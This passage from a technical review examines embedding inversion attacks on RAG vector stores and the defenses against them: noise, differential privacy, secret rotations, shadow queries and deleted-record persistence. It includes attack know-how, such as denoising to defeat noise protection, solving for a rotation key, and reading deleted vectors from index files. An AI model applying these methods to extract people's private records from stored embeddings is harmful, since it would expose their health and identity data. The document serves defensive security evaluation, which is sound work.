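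"Health-related instructions" are chatbot prompts that contain a word such as "symptom" or "vaccine". The study included no clinical notes or patient records. Many health questions begin in the same few ways, which may make them easier to reconstruct, though Elaasar and Lopes did not test this.

With 800 texts, the margin of error on 47.4% is about ±3.5 points, which accounts only for the choice of texts. Elaasar and Lopes trained each inversion model once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. They also ran no control without the stolen vector, which would have shown how much a language model can guess from typical phrasing. Guessing is unlikely to produce exact matches for nearly half of the health questions, but it could easily raise the scores for similar wording.

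The attack was also run far from its strongest setting. In the original experiments, switching from greedy correction to beam search more than doubled exact matches for GTR-base. Morris and colleagues recovered 66% of the short Quora questions exactly with a more thorough search, though with a different text source. The 47.4% is therefore better read as the result of one moderate attack than as a limit on what the vectors reveal.

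### What recovery scores say about harm

Most papers on embedding inversion report three kinds of score, none of which measures harm directly. Exact match counts only perfect reconstructions, so it misses one that keeps every sensitive fact but drops a single "the". Token F1 and BLEU measure shared wording, but BLEU penalises changes in word order more heavily than token F1 because it counts matching sequences of one to four words. Semantic scores, such as cosine similarity or BERTScore, which compares words in context, measure similarity of meaning.

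The table shows scores for three possible reconstructions of an invented record: "Maria Keller takes 50 mg of sertraline each morning for depression." The scoring counts whole words and ignores capitalization. F1 and BLEU run from 0 to 100.

| Reconstruction | Exact match | F1 | BLEU | What an intruder would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller takes 150 mg of sertraline each morning for depression | No | 91 | 70 | The right person, drug and condition, but the wrong dose |
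| Maria Kellner takes 50 mg of sertraline each morning for depression | No | 91 | 81 | The right treatment, but the wrong person |
| Keller Maria depression sertraline | No | 53 | 0 | The right person, drug and condition, but no dose |

The first reconstruction gets 10 of the 11 words right. That is enough to expose Maria Keller's illness, but anyone who relied on the dose would be badly misled. The second names the wrong person but has a higher BLEU score, because an error near the start of a sentence breaks fewer of the word sequences that BLEU counts. The third has a low BLEU score but reveals as much about her illness as the first.

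Real reconstructions contain the same kinds of error. In one of the clinical notes, vec2text changed the surname Arntson to Arpson but kept the fact that the note was about an infant on a breathing tube. In an example from Elaasar and Lopes, a question about early warning signs of diabetes in adults became one about symptoms and treatment. They did not measure how often names, numbers or other sensitive details survived, and their BERTScores, which were above 87 out of 100 for all types of prose, do not show this.

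A model judge comes closer to measuring harm if it is asked a suitable question. The ZSInvert study used GPT-4 to judge whether a reconstructed email leaked "any information about the original email". With one embedding model, GPT-4 answered yes for 92% of emails, even though the average token F1 was only 22. This shows that fragments can be revealing. But "any information" includes an email's general subject, so the 92% does not measure the share of emails that exposed a secret. The study also did not test how often GPT-4 would answer yes when given a reconstruction of a different email.

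### Passages of realistic length

Most of the striking results come from texts of 32 tokens or fewer, but a RAG passage often has several hundred. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on collections with texts of up to 128 tokens, and Seputis and colleagues repeated some of these tests. The table shows results for five collections that both teams used, with ada-002 as the embedding model.

| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU, original | BLEU, reproduction | Token F1, original | Token F1, reproduction |
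|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Signal-1M | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 80.1 |
| MS MARCO web passages | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Natural Questions | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| TREC-News | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 51.5 | 36.4 |

Recovery generally got worse as the texts got longer. In the reproduction, MS MARCO was a partial exception, probably because the inversion model was trained on text from that collection. The reproduction's lower scores on other collections may be due to different versions of the inversion model and different samples, since the original team used as few as 90 texts for some collections. For an unfamiliar collection, the lower figures are the safer estimate of what the released tool can do.

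Exact recovery would become rarer with length even if every token were equally easy to recover, since one error is enough to spoil a match. For ada-002, the original rate was 60.9% at about 32 tokens. If the chance of getting each token right had stayed the same, the rate at 81 tokens would have been

$$0.609^{\,80.9/31.8}\approx0.28$$

The measured rate was 8%. Each token therefore also seems harder to recover in longer texts, although the two results came from separately trained inversion models.

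ZSInvert's scores changed much less with length. With Contriever, its token F1 was 52 for 16-token texts, 48 for 64-token texts and 53 for 128-token texts, but the cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction fell from 0.81 to 0.73 over the same range. Longer English texts share more common words such as "the" and "of" whatever their subject, so F1 may stay steady even when the reconstructions lose specific detail.

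The original evaluations of vec2text and ZSInvert included no texts longer than 128 tokens. Longer passages are not necessarily safe, because a vector can be large enough to encode them in full. A 300-token passage from a 32,000-token vocabulary contains at most about 4,500 bits of information, while an embedding of 768 32-bit numbers has room for 24,576. Recovery depends on how much of the passage the embedding model preserves, and the model was trained to support search rather than to store every word.

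Some parts of a long passage may be easier to recover than others. Schuhmacher and colleagues found that two embedding models represented the start of a long document better than the rest. If inversion follows the same pattern, a patient's name in the first line would be easier to recover than a dose near the end. None of these inversion studies tested for this pattern.

The evidence suggests that an attacker can recover the subject and some details of a passage of about 100 tokens, but seldom its full wording. There is too little evidence to estimate a recovery rate for passages of several hundred tokens. Inversion has worked best on short texts, so stores of users' questions, chat messages, document titles or single database fields are probably more exposed.

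### Testing a store with synthetic records

An organisation can measure the risk to its own store with invented records, which avoids creating another readable copy of real ones. The records should look like the real documents, but their names, conditions and amounts should come from random combinations so that a language model cannot guess one detail from another. A test can then proceed as follows:

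1. Put the synthetic documents through the pipeline's normal chunking and embedding, and save their vectors in a separate store.
2. Give the vectors, but not the texts, to the person who runs the inversion. The data used to train the inversion models must not include the test records.
3. State what this person may use, such as queries to the embedding model or only the vectors.
4. Check each reconstruction for the sensitive details, as well as scoring its overall similarity.
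5. Compare each reconstruction with a different record too, to find out how often details match by chance.

The vectors should be in the form an intruder would find, including any noise, transformation or encryption, and any vectors that remain after deletion.

Suppose the tester writes 200 short records of about 30 tokens each and 200 long ones of about 300 tokens each. The invented counts in the table show how many reconstructions contain each detail.

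| Detail | Short, right record | Short, different record | Long, right record | Long, different record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 118 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Condition | 164 | 9 | 110 | 9 |
| Dose | 92 | 22 | 30 | 22 |
| Name and condition together | 104 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Reconstructions of the long passages clearly reveal conditions, since 55% contain the right one and fewer than 5% match a different record. The right dose appears in 15% of these reconstructions, but 11% match by chance because the records use only a few common doses. With 200 records, this 4-point gap is too small to distinguish from noise.

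The last row is the closest to a measure of actual harm, because revealing a condition usually hurts someone only if it can be linked to them. Nine of 200 long passages is 4.5%. At that rate, a store of 100,000 passages would expose 4,500, and the exact-match score could still be zero.

The tester should also save the cosine between each reconstruction's embedding and the stolen vector, because an attacker who can query the embedding model can compute it too. A low average recovery rate can understate the risk if the attacker can use this score to pick out the successful reconstructions. Suppose 14 of the long reconstructions have a cosine above 0.95 and contain a name, and the name is right in 10 of them. An attacker who reads only those 14 would find the right name 71% of the time, even though the method recovers names from only 6% of the long passages overall.

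How much a test that recovers nothing shows depends on the strength of the attack. If none of 200 names is recovered, the true rate for that attack could still be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 names in a store of 100,000 passages with one name each. The report should give the embedding model, the length of the passages, the inversion method, the number of correction rounds and whether the search kept several candidates. With vec2text on GTR-base, keeping several candidates alone raised the recovery rate from 41% to 92%.

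## Protecting stored embeddings

An operator can alter stored vectors to make them harder to invert, but search uses much of the same information as inversion. If the laptop shop replaced its vectors with random numbers, a thief would learn nothing and the assistant would find nothing. A protection is therefore a trade-off, and a test report needs these results together:

- recall@k before and after, at the k the pipeline uses
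- the text or sensitive details recovered by an attacker who knows about the protection, as well as by one who does not
- the same attack's scores on unprotected vectors and on vectors with no usable information
- the added time and storage

The score on useless vectors matters because any two English texts share some words. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, ran vec2text on vectors of Wikipedia passages. The reconstructions had a ROUGE-L of 0.207 for unprotected vectors and 0.073 for vectors drowned in noise. With s for the score under protection, s₁ for the unprotected score and s₀ for the useless vectors, the share of the attack's gain that survives is

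$$\frac{s-s_0}{s_1-s_0}$$

Compressing each coordinate to a single bit, for example, lowered ROUGE-L to 0.123, which the study reports as 59% of the unprotected score. By the formula, only 37% of the gain remained. With the more common 8-bit compression, the score was 0.193 and 90% of the gain remained.

### Adding noise

The simplest alteration adds a small random number to each coordinate, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. A common choice is σ = 0.01. In a vector of 768 dimensions, the added noise has a typical length of σ√768, or 0.28, which is large compared with a vector of length 1. But the noise points in a random direction, so it changes a passage's dot product with any one question by only about 0.01. Search compares these dot products, so its results barely change. Inversion is affected by all of the noise because it uses the whole vector.

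Vec2text has a further problem if the embedding service also adds noise to the embeddings of the attacker's guesses. The difference between the stolen vector and the guess's vector then contains two independent noise terms, with a combined length of about 0.39. As the guess improves, the useful part of the difference shrinks but the noise does not, so the corrections start to follow the noise. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, call this the "Double Noise Trap".

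Their attack, DAEI, first trains a neural network h to remove noise. The attacker has no clean vectors to train it on, but can use Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the distance to the clean vector from the noisy vector y alone:

$$\lVert h(y)-y\rVert^2+2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y)-d\sigma^2$$

Here d is the number of dimensions, and div h(y) measures how closely the output follows small changes in the input. A network that returns y unchanged has a divergence of d and scores dσ², the expected squared length of the noise. To score lower, a network's output has to follow the fluctuations in y less closely while staying near y. DAEI then trains the denoiser together with the inversion model, and cleans both the stolen vector and the guess's vector before each correction.

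The table gives recovery scores out of 100 with σ = 0.01, for texts of up to 32 tokens.

| Vectors and attack | GTR-base: BLEU | GTR-base: token F1 | GTE-base: BLEU | GTE-base: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean vectors, vec2text | 62.5 | 86.6 | 43.9 | 76.2 |
| Noisy vectors, vec2text | 13.5 | 50.1 | 8.5 | 32.2 |
| Noisy vectors, vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 58.1 | 12.5 | 39.6 |
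| Noisy vectors, DAEI | 48.8 | 77.2 | 31.5 | 63.4 |

DAEI recovered most of the wording despite the noise, which would have looked like strong protection in a test with ordinary vec2text. The attacker needs to know the noise level σ, but can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times. DAEI also tolerated an incorrect σ. After training at σ = 0.01, it still reached an F1 of 72.0 on GTR-base vectors with twice as much noise.

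Wang and colleagues gave their attacker only noisy outputs. If the shop used a public embedding model, the attacker could compute clean vectors and train the denoiser on them directly, which should be easier.

They did not measure how the noise affects search. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, using samples of ten public collections and NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. With σ = 0.01, NDCG changed by between −0.013 and +0.008. With σ = 0.02, it fell from 0.243 to 0.206 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The two studies used different texts, but together they suggest that noise weak enough to preserve search quality gives short texts little protection from a prepared attacker.

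### What differential privacy adds

Operators who add noise with σ = 0.01 usually choose the value because search survives it. Differential privacy works the other way round and sets the noise by a limit on what anyone can infer. A randomised method M, which turns a text into a noisy vector, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two texts x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]+\delta$$

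With a small ε and a tiny δ, the shop's returns policy and its holiday notice would produce any given vector with almost equal probability, so a thief could hardly tell which text it came from. This limit holds against every attack, including denoising, because processing the output cannot weaken it. The limit loosens when one person has several records. For example, ten passages about the same patient, each protected with ε = 1, can together reveal as much as ε = 10 allows.

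Chakraborttii and colleagues set the noise with a standard formula:

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Δ is the greatest possible distance between two clean vectors. With their values, Δ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives σ ≈ 4.84/ε. At ε = 1, the noise is about 134 times as long as the vector, and recall@10 was 0%. At ε = 100, where the formal limit guarantees almost no privacy, recall@10 was only 55.8%. By the same formula, σ = 0.01 corresponds to an ε of about 484.

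Even these values make the method look better than it is. Two vectors of length 1 can be 2 apart, not 1, which doubles the noise needed. The usual proof of the formula also covers only ε below 1. Some of the cosine similarities in the same table look wrong too. At ε = 100, noise of the stated size should leave a cosine of about 0.6, but the study gives 0.95.

ROUGE-L never fell below 0.073 under differential privacy, so the study concludes that the defense suppresses recovery without eliminating it. But fluent, unrelated text achieves the same score, so 0.073 is not evidence that any text was still being recovered. The main objection to differential privacy is the loss of search, at least when the operator adds this kind of noise to every coordinate of a finished embedding.

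### Secret rotations

A rotation avoids the loss of search altogether. The operator multiplies every stored vector and every question's vector by the same secret orthogonal matrix T, which turns the whole space without changing lengths or angles:

$$(Tu)\cdot(Tv)=u\cdot v$$

In the shop's two-dimensional example, a quarter turn moves the question from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8) and the returns passage from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is still 0.96, but an inversion model trained on unrotated vectors now receives vectors that correspond to the wrong meanings.

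Chakraborttii and colleagues rotated 500 vectors and ran vec2text on them. ROUGE-L was 0.073, no better than for useless vectors. Reversing the rotation with the key raised the score to 0.215, against 0.207 for unrotated vectors. Reversal restores the original vectors, so this small difference is not evidence about the protection. In their scenario, the key is in a configuration file on the server, where an intruder who can copy the index may well find it too.

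Storing the rotation key separately from the embeddings helps, but an attacker may be able to calculate it. Someone who knows the embedding model and has about 768 texts with their rotated vectors can use linear algebra to solve for a 768-dimensional rotation, provided the texts' original embeddings are linearly independent. At the shop, forum posts could supply those texts. A rotation also leaves duplicates and clusters visible, and vec2vec, which translates between unknown embedding spaces, might work on a large rotated store without any known texts. The *Ghost Vectors* experiment did not test either attack.

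A secret scaling factor is even weaker protection because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an attacker can undo it by rescaling every vector to length 1.

### Hiding the query

STEER, described in *Transform Before You Query* (He, Fei and colleagues, 2025), protects the user's question from the search provider and leaves the stored vectors unchanged. The user embeds the question with a small local model, and a mapping converts the result into an approximate vector in the provider's embedding space. The mapping is learned from harmless texts embedded by both the local model and the provider's model. The provider receives only the converted vector.

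According to the abstract, recall@100 drops by "less than 5%" in most cases. RAG pipelines usually retrieve far fewer than 100 passages, and the loss is larger at those smaller cutoffs. The table gives results for Natural Questions with all-MiniLM-L12-v2 as the local model.

| Query vector | Recall@5 | Recall@20 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own model | 0.628 | 0.806 | 0.907 |
| STEER, neural mapping | 0.540 | 0.716 | 0.853 |
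| STEER, linear mapping | 0.249 | 0.406 | 0.581 |

With the neural mapping, vec2text's ROUGE-L fell from 77.4 to 22.0 out of 100, and its BLEU fell from 52.5 to 2.2. The reconstructed text sometimes still revealed the subject. For example, vec2text turned a question about where the body best absorbs "fe" into a garbled text about the absorption of iron.

He et al. argue that the provider cannot guess the mapping because users have endless choices of local model and method. But many users would pick one of a few popular models, and a provider could train an inversion model on vectors mapped from those. He et al. did not test this attack.

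### Shadow queries

Feng and colleagues keep each document's own vector out of the store. A language model, QwQ-32B, writes ten varied questions or search phrases that the document could answer. The system embeds these "shadow queries", stores their vectors in random order, and keeps a list that links each one to its document. When a user asks a question, the system finds the most similar shadow query and retrieves the document linked to it.

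The effect on search varied by collection, with NDCG changes ranging from −0.075 to +0.038. Recall@10 fell from 0.66 to 0.55 on ArguAna, the worst-affected collection. The table shows how much text an attacker recovered, measured by ROUGE-1 (single-word overlap) and averaged over the ten collections.

| Protection | Attack | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Vec2text | 0.91 |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | Vec2text | 0.40 |
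| Shadow queries | Vec2text on one vector | 0.27 |
| Shadow queries | Vec2text on ten similar vectors, then a language model combines the results | 0.34 |

The shadow queries have an average ROUGE-1 of 0.28 with their documents, so an attacker who recovered one perfectly would score about the same as the 0.27. That score therefore doesn't show that the vectors resist inversion. The protection comes from how little of the document one query contains, but even a short query can reveal sensitive information. For the invented record about Maria Keller's sertraline, a natural shadow query would be "What does Maria Keller take for depression?", which reveals her name and condition.

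In the last attack in the table, the attacker had to guess which vectors belonged together. An intruder who also copied the list of links would know this and might do better than 0.34. The recovery tests used documents cut to 32 tokens, so the results for longer passages are unknown.

The method calls a language model for every document and stores ten times as many vectors. For 100,000 passages, with 768 32-bit numbers per vector, storage grows from about 0.3 to 3 gigabytes. The study reports neither running time nor storage.

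### Deleted records

Many vector stores use a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) index, a graph that links each vector to its near neighbours. A search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the question's vector. Removing a vector would break paths through the graph, so a database may mark it as deleted and leave it out of the results instead of erasing it.

Chakraborttii and colleagues loaded 5,000 records into each of three systems and deleted 500:

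- In ChromaDB, the interface no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers read all 500 vectors from the index file, practically unchanged.
- The HNSW index they used from FAISS, a search library, offers no deletion at all, so the vectors stayed.
- In Weaviate, they could not read the file format. Disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after deletion, which fits persistence but does not prove it.

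Vec2text works on these leftover vectors as it does on any others. It recovered the patient's surname from 49.9% of 1,000 synthetic clinical records, but produced no correct surnames from 200 vectors of pure noise. On 100 real intensive-care notes, the same inversion model recovered almost nothing.

Their remedy, epoch key rotation, encrypts a user's vectors when that user asks for deletion, then destroys the key. The bytes stay on disk, but nobody can read them without the key. Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, while rebuilding the index took 2.25 seconds.

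The study's comparison is unfair to rebuilding. It counts a rebuild as useless because an intruder may have copied the file beforehand, but key rotation cannot protect earlier copies either, as the paper's limitations section notes. Deleting the key may not destroy it, because an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common small database, can leave it recoverable from unused space in the file. The encrypted vectors also remain in the graph as meaningless points, and recall@10 was 90.4% until they were removed. The system signs a record of each rotation, but the record cannot prove that no copy survives.

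### An order of work for an operator

Altering vectors comes last here because it reduces search quality or requires extra computation, and because it is pointless while readable text is stored beside the vectors. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found none that discussed protecting that text in the vector database.

1. Classify the text. The operator finds out which sources contain names, health details or secrets, and leaves out what the assistant does not need. This is ordinary practice, though inversion experiments support starting with short texts. Blanket redaction can ruin search. When He and colleagues anonymised queries, recall@100 on Natural Questions fell from 0.907 to 0.316.
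2. Restrict and log access, including access to index files and backups, because copying a file leaves no trace in the database's query log. This too is ordinary practice with little research behind it. Bodea and colleagues scored access control at 0.65 for relevance but 0.17 for maturity, on scales from 0 to 1.
3. Separate customers' data, with an index for each customer or a permission filter that applies before the search. None of the experiments above tested this. An operator can check it by storing a unique phrase for one customer and searching for it with another's account.
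4. Encrypt disks, backups and traffic, and keep the keys in a separate service. The support comes from established cryptography, and vec2text recovered nothing from encrypted vectors in *Ghost Vectors*. Encryption on disk does not stop an intruder who queries the running database with valid credentials. Searching without decrypting would, but He and colleagues cite a time of nearly two days for one query over 4,096 items with fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data.
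5. Verify deletion. The operator adds an invented record, deletes it, and looks for its vector in the index file and the backups. The ChromaDB and FAISS results directly support this step. If the vector is still there, the operator needs to rebuild the index and set an expiry date for old backups.
6. Consider altering vectors if a remaining threat justifies it, such as a hosting company that must search the vectors but should not learn the text. A rotation with the key held elsewhere costs no recall, and shadow queries expose less of each document. Both have experimental support, but only on short texts and against few attacks, so the operator should repeat the recovery test on the pipeline's own passages with an attacker who knows the method.
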